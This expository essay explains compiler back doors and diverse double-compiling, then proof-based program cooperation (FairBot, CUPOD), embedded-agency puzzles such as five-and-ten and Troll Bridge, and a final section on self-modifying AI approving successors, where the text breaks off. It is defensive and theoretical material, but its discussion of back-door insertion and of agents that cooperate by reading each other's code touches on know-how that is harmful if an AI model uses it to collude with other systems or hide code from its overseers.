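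A toy example shows how the test works. A processor can double a number by adding it to itself (ADD) or by shifting its binary digits one place to the left (SHIFT). Suppose that the source code s of compiler A contains a doubling somewhere, and that, according to s, the compiler should translate doublings as ADD. An unrelated compiler T translates them as SHIFT. We can then describe each executable by how it doubles numbers and whether it contains a back door:

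| Executable | If A is honest | If A has a back door |
|---|---|---|
| A, as supplied | ADD | ADD + back door |
| c(s, A) | ADD | ADD + back door |
| B = c(s, T) | SHIFT | SHIFT |
| c(s, B) | ADD | ADD |
| Is c(s, B) identical to A? | yes | no |

The second row is the self-compilation test, which A passes whether or not it contains the back door. In the third row, T compiles A's source code, s, producing a new executable, B. B differs from A because T translates doublings differently. But B is a working version of the compiler that s describes, so B translates doublings as ADD. In the fourth row, B compiles s again, and its output contains ADD, just as an A without the back door does. Neither of the last two executables contains the back door, because A took no part in making them.

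The same reasoning applies to compilers of any size. An honest A and B both behave as s specifies, although their bytes differ, so they must produce the same output from the same input. Compiling s with either one therefore gives the same result: c(s, B) = c(s, A) = A.

The test runs each of the two executables once on the same job and compares the results byte by byte, which any computer can do in moments. It therefore never has to decide whether the executables themselves are equivalent. The method does not assume that A and T produce the same code, and T may even generate code for a different type of processor. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes the belief that they must produce the same code as a persistent misunderstanding.

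The 2005 paper covered only compilers built from their own source code, as in this example. In the general case, a different "parent" compiler produced A. T first compiles the parent's source code, and the resulting compiler then compiles A's.

### The assumptions and the proof

The test depends on conditions that a user has to check separately:

- T translates the source code correctly, including any non-standard features of the language that it uses.
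- T contains nothing that would tamper with this particular compilation. It may be slow or have bugs, or even back doors, that do not affect the result.
- The compiler that s describes is deterministic, so that it produces the same output whenever it receives the same input. T itself need not be.
- The computer and the comparison program are trustworthy, and the tester has obtained the same executable that people actually use.

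Wheeler first tried to prove by hand that the method works, but he found the proofs very hard to check or change. They also didn't account for the fact that the compilations might run on different computers. He then wrote the assumptions in first-order logic and used a program called Prover9 to search for proofs. A second program, Ivy, checked each step, and a third, Mace4, showed that the assumptions do not contradict one another.

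Wheeler discovered that he needed three theorems rather than one. The first states that if the final result is identical to A, then A does exactly what its source code specifies. The second states that the final result and A will be identical under normal conditions. The third derives one of the second theorem's assumptions from others that may be easier to verify.

The first theorem requires a T that compiles the source code accurately, because otherwise the test could miss a back door. Only the second theorem requires the compiler to be deterministic. If it isn't, the test may raise a false alarm but will not give false reassurance. A match is therefore much more informative than a mismatch, which shows only that at least one assumption is false.

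Even a match shows only that the source code accurately represents the executable. Someone still has to read the source code, and malicious source code can look innocent. Wheeler cites a 2003 attempt to slip a back door into Linux with two lines of code that used "=" where a reader would expect "==". The developers caught it because their records showed an unexplained change.

### What happened when Wheeler ran the test

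Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. The first was tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC in the role of T. The results did not match, and after a laborious search Wheeler traced the difference to two faults in tcc, neither of them malicious. One was an error in handling 8-bit numbers, which made tcc choose longer forms of some instructions than necessary. The other was that tcc left two bytes unset when storing a type of number that uses only 10 of its 12 bytes, so the contents of those two bytes could vary. Once he had worked around both faults, the executables matched exactly.

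The next trial was the only one of the four with an actual back door. It used two small Lisp compilers by the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk, one clean and one deliberately corrupted. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source code. Diverse double-compiling confirmed the clean compiler and exposed the corrupted one, and a comparison of the files immediately showed extra code that dealt with a login program.

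The fourth compiler was GCC, which Wheeler chose to show that the method works at industrial scale. He had hoped to test the copy shipped with the Linux distribution Fedora, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it had built that copy. After many failed attempts, he built a new one, and the test succeeded. The main practical obstacle at the time was poor record-keeping.

### Could both compilers have the same back door?

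If T and A contain matching back doors, the test fails to detect them. Jeremiah Orians, who works on building systems up from tiny programs, argued in the mailing-list thread *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson* (2023) that double-compiling works only if T is already trustworthy or the two compilers do not share a compromise. He said that anyone without evidence of one or the other has solved nothing. Wheeler answered that his dissertation explains how to obtain such compilers and that the various defences support one another.

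The objection is logically correct, but it requires a very specific coincidence. When T compiles A's source code, T's back door has to insert code that will later produce A's back door, byte for byte. If T tampers with the compilation in any other way that affects the result, the files differ and the tester is alerted. Cox observes that the tester doesn't need to know which compiler is suspect, because a match means that both are clean or both have the same back door.

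An attacker also has to corrupt A in advance, while the tester can choose T afterwards, use several different compilers in turn, or write a new one and keep it secret. T only has to compile one program, so it can be small, slow and simple enough to check by hand. These advantages depend on T being independent of A. A compiler built with A would be a poor choice, since A could have inserted malicious code into it.

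Separately written compilers may not be fully independent. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson had many programmers write the same program separately, and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that accidental errors cluster because some parts of a task are difficult for everyone, but nobody writes a self-copying back door by accident. His argument is persuasive for unrelated compilers, but it doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately corrupts several popular ones.

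The first public use of the method by others was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler intended as a starting point for building other software. Its developers compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc. The results were identical. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it increased confidence only to a limited extent, because the three distributions are not fully independent of each other. They share a compiler family and many other components.

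Evron (2009) raised another objection in a mailing-list reply to Wheeler, arguing that the same problem exists above and below the compiler until people take something on faith. Wheeler's answer is to count more of the system as part of the "compiler" and test that too. This works for operating systems and other software. It is much harder for processors, because chips are far more difficult to compare than files, and researchers have shown that a single employee at a chip factory could plant a back door with as little as one extra logic gate.

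### Infected compilers in practice

Attackers have repeatedly corrupted the tools that programmers use. In 2009 researchers found the Induc virus, which infected copies of the Delphi compiler so that every program they compiled carried it. In 2015 a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for writing iPhone apps, put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps, by one security firm's estimate. In 2019 the security company Kaspersky disclosed that attackers had changed a single line in game companies' development software, making it use a malicious library instead of a Microsoft one.

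In all three cases the programs' source code was clean, as in Thompson's attack, but the attackers relied on infected installations or fake copies instead of a compiler that recognises its own source code. Wheeler's only example of the complete attack outside a laboratory is an anecdote. A programmer named Mike Stute recalled finding that a former graduate student had altered a university compiler in this way, and that recompiling it from source did not help. Cox thinks few attackers need such an elaborate method, because people routinely run executables and download code that nobody has checked.

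### Reproducible builds

Diverse double-compiling, like any check that rebuilds software and compares the results, requires *reproducible builds*, meaning that the same source code, compiled with the same tools, always gives the same executable. Many projects fail this condition for trivial reasons. Compilers insert the date, the user's name or the name of the current folder into their output, or process files in whatever order the computer supplies them.

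Removing these differences takes patient work, but many projects have done much of it. Debian aims to make every package in its Linux distribution reproducible, Fedora has a similar programme, and anyone can rebuild and verify the privacy-oriented system Tails. The Yocto project, which produces Linux systems for embedded devices, automatically tests whether each build is reproducible. Go's developers have published programs for verifying their compiler, and used them to verify the copy in one version of Ubuntu without running Ubuntu.

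For software that is not yet reproducible, Wheeler recommends a weaker standard that allows harmless differences such as dates. It is easier to meet, but someone has to decide which differences are harmless.

Reproducible builds are a good defence against an attacker who tampers with one company's build process, since outsiders who rebuild the software will get a different result. They don't stop Thompson's attack on their own, because people who rebuild with the same corrupted compiler will all get the same corrupted executable, and the matching results will make it look safe. To detect the attack, someone also has to use a compiler that doesn't descend from the corrupted one.

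### Starting from a program small enough to read

One way to get such a compiler is to build it from almost nothing. Fisher points out that the chain of compilers is finite, so the common description "turtles all the way down" is misleading. He proposes starting with a handwritten program that only converts hexadecimal digits, typed as text, into the corresponding binary file. A programmer can use it to create a slightly more capable program, use that to create the next, and eventually reach a C compiler.

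Several *bootstrappable builds* projects follow this plan. The Linux distribution Guix can start from a seed of 357 bytes, short enough to print and inspect on paper. A critic in the 2023 thread objected that fetching the seed and the source code already requires several megabytes of other executables, and Orians replied that the seed was available in printed form. That answers the concern about the seed, but running it still requires an operating system kernel. Another project, builder-hex0, supplies a minimal kernel so that the process does not depend on a ready-made one.

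Go achieves a similar result more simply, because no version of its compiler has to compile itself. Anyone can use Go 1.4, whose source code is in C, to build Go 1.5, and continue from there to the current version. If the C compiler used to build Go 1.4 has no back door, there is no step at which one could survive only in an executable.

Laurent Huberdeau's *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell* (January 2026) starts the build from the shell, the program that interprets typed commands on Unix-like systems. The shell is also an executable that an attacker could corrupt, but many independently written shells exist, so a sceptic can repeat the whole build with a different one and compare the results.

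## Programs that read each other's code before acting

Thompson's back door escaped notice because the source code did not contain it. Game theorists have studied the opposite situation, in which nothing is hidden and two programs read each other's complete source code before they act. Such programs can still be very hard to predict. Most computer scientists asked to guess whether two FairBots cooperate have guessed wrong.

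### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. They score points as follows:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 points each | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
| You defect | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 1 point each |

If the other player cooperates, you get 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, but two players who both defect get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

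In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know everything about each other's rationality should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes J. V. Howard's version of the argument, which compares the players to two good students who get the same answer when given the same arithmetic problem. Each player can therefore expect the other to make the same choice, and both do better by cooperating, for 2 points each, than by defecting, for 1 each. The argument's weakness is its assumption that the other player reasons in the same way, which people have no means of checking.

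In the 1980s Ken Binmore considered players that are computer programs and exchange their code before the game, although he still regarded cooperation as irrational. Howard and R. P. McAfee each described a program that cooperates with a copy of itself and never cooperates with an opponent that defects. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz treated the choice of program as a game. Two designers each submit a program, each program reads the other's source code and returns a move, and the moves determine the designers' scores. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither designer could score more by changing only their own program.

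The usual argument for defecting assumes that the other player's move stays fixed when you change yours. In the new game, the other program stays fixed, but its move may change because it reads the program you submit.

### A program that cooperates only with its exact copies

The program that Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz described now usually goes by the name CliqueBot:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
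    if opponent == CliqueBot.source:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

It needs its own source code for the comparison, and it can obtain this in the same way as a quine.

Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 points each. If one designer submits anything else, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and that designer gets at most 1 point. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium.

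CliqueBot compares programs' text rather than their behaviour, so an extra space, a renamed variable or a translation into another programming language is enough to make two otherwise identical CliqueBots defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A designer could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it, and CliqueBot would defect against any program missing from the list, however cooperative that program was.

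A program would do better to base its decision on what its opponent will do. It could find out by running the opponent's code, but two programs that simply run each other never finish. FairBot instead searches for a proof of what the opponent will do.

### FairBot and its proof budget

With the proof search as a separate function, FairBot is as short as CliqueBot:

```
def FairBot_k(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, opponent, "opponent cooperates with FairBot_k"):
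        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The number k is the proof budget, the maximum length of the proofs the program checks. Critch and colleagues call the program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

The budget can change the result even against a trivial opponent. If FairBot meets a program that always cooperates, it defects with a budget of 10 characters, because no proof about the opponent is that short, but cooperates once the budget is large enough for it to find a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains why a sufficient budget must exist. The formal system can prove once, for every budget k, that this opponent cooperates with FairBot_k, and that general proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, and even a trillion has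 only 13. As k grows, it soon exceeds the total length of the proof.

FairBot cannot be exploited as long as its formal system is sound. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates, and in a sound system every provable statement is true, so it never gets 0 points. Against a program that always defects, FairBot defects at every budget, because the statement it tries to prove is false.

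### Three arguments that two FairBots defect

It is much less obvious what FairBot_k does when it meets a copy of itself. It cooperates only if it first finds a proof, at most k characters long, that FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k. Critch and colleagues describe three common ways of reasoning about this kind of circularity. Their example is CUPOD, FairBot's mirror image, but the arguments apply directly to FairBot, where anyone following one of the three would predict that both copies defect.

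One approach is to reduce the problem to smaller values of k. Game theorists solve a game with a known number of rounds this way, working out the last round, then the one before it, and so on. The method fails here because there is only one round, and FairBot_k searches for a proof about budget k, not about any smaller budget. This failure does not show that there is no short proof. But someone who has tried only this method may conclude that the question is too hard for any short proof to answer, and therefore that the search finds nothing and FairBot defects.

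Cooperation and defection can both seem possible, since neither appears to lead to a contradiction, but FairBot's code has to return one of them. Both answers look coherent only because we haven't yet worked out which proofs exist. It is a mistake to assume that there is no proof of cooperation, and that FairBot therefore defects, just because nothing seems to favour cooperation. People can make the same mistake about Henkin's sentence.

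Most people are persuaded by an argument from endless regress. Proving that the second program cooperates seems to require proving that it finds a proof that the first one cooperates, which means proving that the first finds a proof about the second, and so on. Such a proof would be infinitely long and would exceed any limit on proof length.

A proof about a program does not have to follow the program's steps, although the regress argument assumes that it does. For example, if a program starts at 0 and adds 2 a trillion times, a proof of a few lines can show, without doing any of the additions, that the result is even. A proof about two FairBots can likewise skip their searches if there is another way to establish how the searches end.

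### Why two FairBots cooperate

The other way uses Löb's theorem. The theorem is easiest to apply if FairBot has no limit on proof length and cooperates exactly when PA has a proof that the opponent cooperates. A real program of this kind would run forever if there were no proof, so Barasz and colleagues treat these unlimited agents as formulas of arithmetic rather than as runnable programs.

Let X be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, X is true exactly if PA proves X. PA proves this equivalence, written X ↔ □X, so X is a Henkin sentence. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves X, and the two FairBots cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev.

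This version assumes the two programs are identical, which would be no improvement on CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues therefore give a second proof for two separately written FairBots. Let A be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first".

1. PA proves □A → B, because the second program cooperates if there is a proof of A. For the same reason, PA proves □B → A.
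2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Combining these, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

No parallel argument shows that the programs defect. Such an argument would need PA to prove that the programs defect if there is a proof that they defect. Nothing in their code establishes this, because neither program searches for a proof of defection. Cooperation and defection are therefore not symmetric, even though they looked equally coherent.

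The second proof doesn't use the programs' text, so two FairBots can cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages or different ways of numbering formulas. Their formal systems can even contradict each other, as long as both include a suitable common core. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a FairBot whose system is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", which still cooperates with a FairBot whose system includes the opposite axiom.

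However, an unsound FairBot of this kind can be exploited. Assuming PA is consistent, an opponent that cooperates only if PA proves 0=1 will always defect. But the unsound system proves that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and gets 0 points.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Löb's theorem guarantees a proof but puts no limit on its length, and a real FairBot stops searching after k characters. Andrew Critch proved a version with limits in 2016 and published it as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019). Write □ₖX for the sentence "X has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the theorem is:

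> Suppose the system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for every k above some number k₁. Then there is a number k₂ such that, for every k above k₂, p(k) has a proof of at most k characters.

Let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it, and FairBot_k cooperates. The system can prove this for every k from the code, so the theorem's condition holds. By the theorem, for every sufficiently large k, p(k) has a proof short enough for FairBot_k to find, so both copies find one and cooperate.

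The proof always fits, even though a larger budget also means a longer search to reason about. This is because k appears in the proof only as a number. In the formulation of Critch and colleagues, the system uses a single proof to show that p(k) holds for *all* k above a threshold. As with the opponent that always cooperates, this proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as it takes to write k.

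Proving the theorem is mostly a matter of keeping track of proof lengths. Löb's argument repeatedly moves from a proof of a statement to a proof that the statement *has* a proof, and each move adds characters. Critch and colleagues assume that the second proof is at most some constant number of times as long as the first. They also assume that the system can express every computable function, allows abbreviations, and represents a number k in roughly as many characters as k has digits.

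The published proof had a gap. Levine reports that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found it while checking a list of open problems, and that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. The result about FairBots still holds. Duclaux and colleagues proved it again for a specific system, PA with two extra symbols for the moves, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. They do not need the assumption about constant multiples, because they prove it is enough for the length of the second proof to be at most a polynomial in the length of the first, as it is in their system.

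Two FairBots with a large enough budget are also a program equilibrium. Each designer gets 2 points and could get more only by submitting a program that defects while FairBot cooperates, which cannot happen. Duclaux and colleagues looked for equilibria among eight programs, including FairBot, and allowed designers to choose among them at random. FairBot was the only program that both designers used with some probability in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

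FairBot also cooperates with many programs that are not FairBots. Roughly, for this to happen, the opponent must cooperate whenever it can find a short proof that FairBot does, and its search must allow longer proofs when the other program's source code is longer. FairBot may not cooperate with opponents whose code is needlessly complicated, because it must first verify within its search limit that they will cooperate.

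### How often people guess wrong

Critch and colleagues mention in a footnote that they put the question about two FairBots to a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members at several talks. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. Most relied on the regress argument.

The poll was informal, with no published protocol. Its figures are round numbers without a breakdown by talk, and it isn't known how the speakers worded the question or counted the answers. Because people discussed the problem first, their answers were not independent, and one confident person could have swayed a whole group. Critch had earlier asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and said that every one of them either guessed defection or reached the right answer by faulty reasoning,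 for example that the programs would cooperate because cooperation gives a better result. This is further evidence, but it comes from the same person, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

The exact percentage therefore deserves little weight, but the direction of the error is informative. A pair of identical programs has only two possible answers, so people who guessed would be right about half the time. An error rate anywhere near 95% suggests that the audiences shared a specific line of reasoning that led them to the wrong answer. The audiences were also well qualified and had time to think and compare notes.

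### CUPOD, which looks kinder than FairBot

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot produces CUPOD, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". It searches for a proof that its opponent defects, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates.

CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates, because a sound proof system can't prove that such an opponent defects. But it can cooperate with an opponent that defects. If proofs are limited to 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof of defection doesn't fit. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, Critch and colleagues are confident that the proof fits. CUPOD therefore seems more generous than FairBot, and many readers expect two CUPODs to cooperate more easily than two FairBots.

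For large k, two CUPODs defect against each other. The proof is the same as for FairBot, except that p(k) stands for "CUPOD_k defects against CUPOD_k". If this statement has a proof of at most k characters, CUPOD_k finds it and defects. The condition of the bounded theorem therefore holds, so such a proof exists for large k.

| | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for a proof that the opponent | cooperates | defects |
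| Move if the search fails | defect | cooperate |
| Result that cannot occur | it cooperates and the opponent defects | it defects and the opponent cooperates |
| Two copies with a very small budget | both defect | both cooperate |
| Two copies with a large budget | both cooperate | both defect |

CUPOD's default of cooperating, which makes it seem kinder, matters only if its search for a proof fails. When two copies of either program meet with a large budget, the search succeeds, so two FairBots prove cooperation and cooperate, while two CUPODs prove defection and defect. A larger budget therefore helps two FairBots but harms two CUPODs, which do better when they can prove nothing about each other. Neither program refers to the points, so the result is the same even though cooperation earns more of them.

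Critch and colleagues suggest that two companies might cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If the companies then open their records to each other, each may come to expect the other to defect, and defect for that reason. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to become more transparent to adopt FairBot-like policies first. The comparison between companies and programs is an analogy, since the theorem applies to programs that search through every proof up to a given length, and no company does that.

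### Do the results depend on rigid logic?

People often ask whether the results would still hold if the programs were less certain of each other. Critch and colleagues answer with a version of FairBot that acts partly at random. It has a second setting, a probability q, and searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q.

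The bounded theorem applies in the same way to the statement "the program cooperates with its copy with probability at least q", so for large k, each copy cooperates with at least that probability. If q is 0.9, each copy defects at most 10% of the time. The chance that either defects is then at most 20%, so both cooperate at least 80% of the time. In general, the probability of mutual cooperation is at least 2q − 1, or at least q² if the two programs' random choices are independent. As q approaches 1, so does the probability of mutual cooperation. Swapping cooperation and defection gives the corresponding result for CUPOD.

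So the surprise doesn't depend on deterministic behaviour or on certainty about the opponent's move. The programs still reason by formal proof, though, even when they prove statements about probabilities. Critch and colleagues think other kinds of reasoning could lead to the same results if the reasoner can represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations and the time or memory they take. They expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities. But they have not proved a theorem about systems that form beliefs in other ways, such as by machine learning, and they leave a general definition of "belief" to future work.

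### Can anyone actually run the search?

FairBot's alphabetical search is finite but extremely slow. Critch and colleagues' code builds strings from 100 printable characters, so there are 10²⁰⁰ strings of length 100 to try, and an interesting proof is much longer than that. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld has argued that this could make the approach unusable, and has proposed programs that simulate each other instead.

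Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second, because only finding a proof is slow, not checking it. Existing software for formal proofs also uses much better methods than alphabetical search. In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that two FairBots built with such software could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer.

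The reply shows that the theorem doesn't require a slow search, but someone must already have found the right proof in order to put it first. The details of the proof also depend on how both programs are written, so a stored proof may not work for a different opponent. To that extent the designer must again prepare for particular opponents, as with CliqueBot's list. This is less of a problem for FairBot than for CliqueBot, because FairBot can still look for another proof if the stored one fails. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and the freedom to write the two programs differently.

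Duclaux and colleagues still regard the full search as computationally impractical, and determine what the programs do by proving theorems about them. This impracticality limits what anyone can build, but the wrong predictions are still wrong, because what a deterministic program would return is a mathematical fact whether or not anyone has the computing power to run it.

It also remains unclear how large the budget must be. Duclaux and colleagues prove that two FairBots cooperate when the budget exceeds some threshold, but do not calculate that threshold. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for a specific formal system as an open problem, and suggests starting with a weak system in which a computer can run the search and record the smallest k at which two programs cooperate.

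## Agents that reason about their own choices and successors

FairBot searches for proofs about another program's move. An agent can make its own decisions in a similar way, by proving what follows from each of its options and taking the one with the best result. Such an agent can take the worse of two options because of a valid proof, even if its formal system is sound, which would seem to prevent such mistakes.

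Most models of rational choice avoid the problem of self-reference by placing the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties that arise when the agent is part of its environment and has to reason about itself as well.

### The five-and-ten problem

There is a $5 bill and a $10 bill on a table, and an agent may take one of them. Write A for its choice and U for the money it gets. The agent reasons in PA, and it knows the rules and its own source code. It works through a list of predictions of the form

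(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

with different numbers for x and y, and looks for a proof of each. When it finds one, it stops and takes the option with the higher predicted payoff.

The obvious prediction is x = 5 and y = 10, and it is easy to prove. But suppose the list begins with another prediction, X, which has x = 5 and y = 0. X looks false, and a sound system proves nothing false, so putting X first seems harmless.

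But in logic "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If the agent doesn't take the $10, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, and so is "if it takes the $10, it gets a million dollars". X is therefore false only if the agent takes the $10. PA can carry out the following argument about the agent's code:

1. Suppose X has a proof. Then the agent finds it, compares 5 with 0, and takes the $5.
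2. Taking the $5 gives $5, so the first half of X is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of X is true because its condition is false.
4. So if X has a proof, X is true. In symbols, □X → X.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The agent finds this proof and takes the $5. Every step is valid and both halves of X are true, but the proof is spurious because "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. It doesn't show what the agent would have received by taking the $10. The agent can't discover its mistake by checking the proof, since the proof is valid. Limiting proof length doesn't help either if the limit is generous, because the bounded version of Löb's theorem supports the same argument.

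Similar reasoning favours the $10 if the list begins with x = 0 and y = 10. The agent then takes the $10, but only because of an equally spurious proof that the $5 is worth nothing. So the outcome depends on the order of the search, which a designer might have considered a detail. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* sets out the argument in numbered steps because the poster doubted that it was valid.

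The example doesn't depend on a contrived list. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* credits Vladimir Slepnev with constructing a concrete agent that reasons in a sound system and still takes the $5 for this reason. The same mechanism defeats DIMCID, a relative of FairBot that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects".

### Ways to block spurious proofs

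One repair is for the agent to stop comparing options and take the first action that it proves is good enough, such as one that brings at least $7. As Fallenstein explains, this agent needs a proof only about the action it then takes. The condition "if I take this action" is therefore true, so the proof can't succeed merely because its condition is false. The drawback is that the agent doesn't look for anything better than the standard its designer set. This might seem minor, because realistic agents can rarely find the best action, let alone prove that it is best.

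The same problem affects a slightly more ambitious design, in which the agent has a fallback action and departs from it only if it can prove that another action gives more. Suppose the fallback is to take the $10. The agent may prove "if I take the $10, I get $1" and "if I take the $5, I get $5", and then take the $5. The first statement is then true because the agent doesn't take the $10. Any agent that compares what it does with what it might have done instead can fail this way.

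A second repair withholds the agent's source code from its own proof search. PA then can't prove what the agent does after finding a proof, so the argument fails at step 1. But this restores a barrier between the agent's decision and the rest of the world, as a comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out. The repair may therefore fail when something else depends on the agent's code, such as a copy of the agent or a program that predicts its choice.

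Slepnev proposed a third repair, the *chicken rule*. If the agent finds a proof that it will not take some option, it immediately takes that option. Suppose PA proved "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing". PA also proves that taking the $10 brings $10, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. But the agent would then find this proof and take the $10, so PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, no such spurious proof exists.

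A sound system never triggers the rule, so the rule is less reckless than it seems. It keeps the agent from proving in advance what it will do, so that none of its options becomes a false condition. However, the agent can't *prove* that the rule will never apply, because that would require it to prove its own system consistent.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, takes advantage of this gap. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which in the simplest version means that PA, the system the agent uses, is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

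| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crosses | 10 | −10 |
| The agent stays | 0 | 0 |

The agent looks for every proof of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff", and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. This procedure has the chicken rule built in. If the agent could prove that it won't take some action, the "if" part would be provably false, so it could also prove that the action leads to the highest possible payoff, and it would then take that action.

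Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that X has a proof, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. According to its code, the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing leads to a payoff of 10 or 0.
3. PA therefore proves two different payoffs for crossing. It can also prove that the agent crosses, by tracing the code, so it proves that two different numbers are equal.
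4. So PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if X has a proof, X is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The agent can easily prove that staying brings 0, so it stays. If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the bridge would have held and the agent would have gained 10 by crossing.

Demski objects to the agent's reasoning rather than its decision. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove its system consistent, so it has no proof that the bridge is safe. But the agent seems wrong to be certain that the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be unsure. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

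Demski compares this to the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who treats the decision to smoke as evidence of having the lesion will refuse to smoke, which does nothing to prevent cancer. The agent at the bridge makes a similar mistake by treating its own crossing as evidence that its logic is broken.

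Not everyone agrees that this is a mistake. One commenter restated the argument so that it sounds sensible: if I cross, I must have proved that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so I had better not cross. Demski concedes that this reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but replies that a chess player has to work out a move's consequences without first assuming that only an insane player would make it. Otherwise the reasoning may be circular, with the player avoiding the move only because it looks insane, and the move looking insane only because the player avoids it.

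A second version makes the error harder to defend. This agent weighs risks using probabilities, and assigns probability zero to anything that logic refutes. If it assigns probability zero to crossing, it crosses, which is the chicken rule again. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The argument from Löb's theorem still works, so the agent is certain that crossing would bring −10. Even if the explosion lost the agent only a millionth of a point and a safe crossing still earned 10, the agent would stay, because it treats the explosion as certain if it crosses and so never weighs the risk against the reward.

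Demski argues that occasionally crossing at random would not teach the agent the truth, because random exploration is too much like the chicken rule. In both cases the agent takes an action for some reason other than its merits. A troll that also punishes exploration restores the argument. The problem is specific to agents that reason logically about themselves. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards and proves nothing, may keep crossing forever if it starts out confident enough.

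The chicken rule therefore blocks one misleading use of Löb's theorem but permits another. Dropping the rule would bring back spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than trolls. An alternative is to interpret "if I did A" differently from the "if" of logic, so that it remains informative when the agent does not do A. Nobody has a full account of such conditionals, and *Troll Bridge* counts against one proposal, which ranks them by the length of proofs. Demski also allows that the problem may be too hard, in which case we would have to accept agents with this weakness.

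### Trusting an exact copy

Agents may also have to decide what will act after them, such as an improved version of themselves or a program that takes over a task. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that an agent that relies on proofs has trouble justifying trust in even an exact copy of itself, a difficulty they called the *Löbian obstacle*. This is counterintuitive, because the copy reasons in the same way as the original. They described agents that approve the construction of similar agents as "tiling", because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

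In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his announcement of the paper, Yudkowsky explained that the purpose of using proofs was to keep risk from accumulating as an AI system repeatedly rewrites itself, not to feel absolutely safe. If each rewrite carries its own 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 rewrites is about 63%. Proofs don't accumulate risk in this way, because they are all as reliable as the axioms behind them.

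Suppose the agent takes an action b only if it has proved "if I take b, the goal is achieved", which we can write as b → G. It is considering whether to build a successor that uses the same formal system and follows the same rule. The natural argument for doing so is short:

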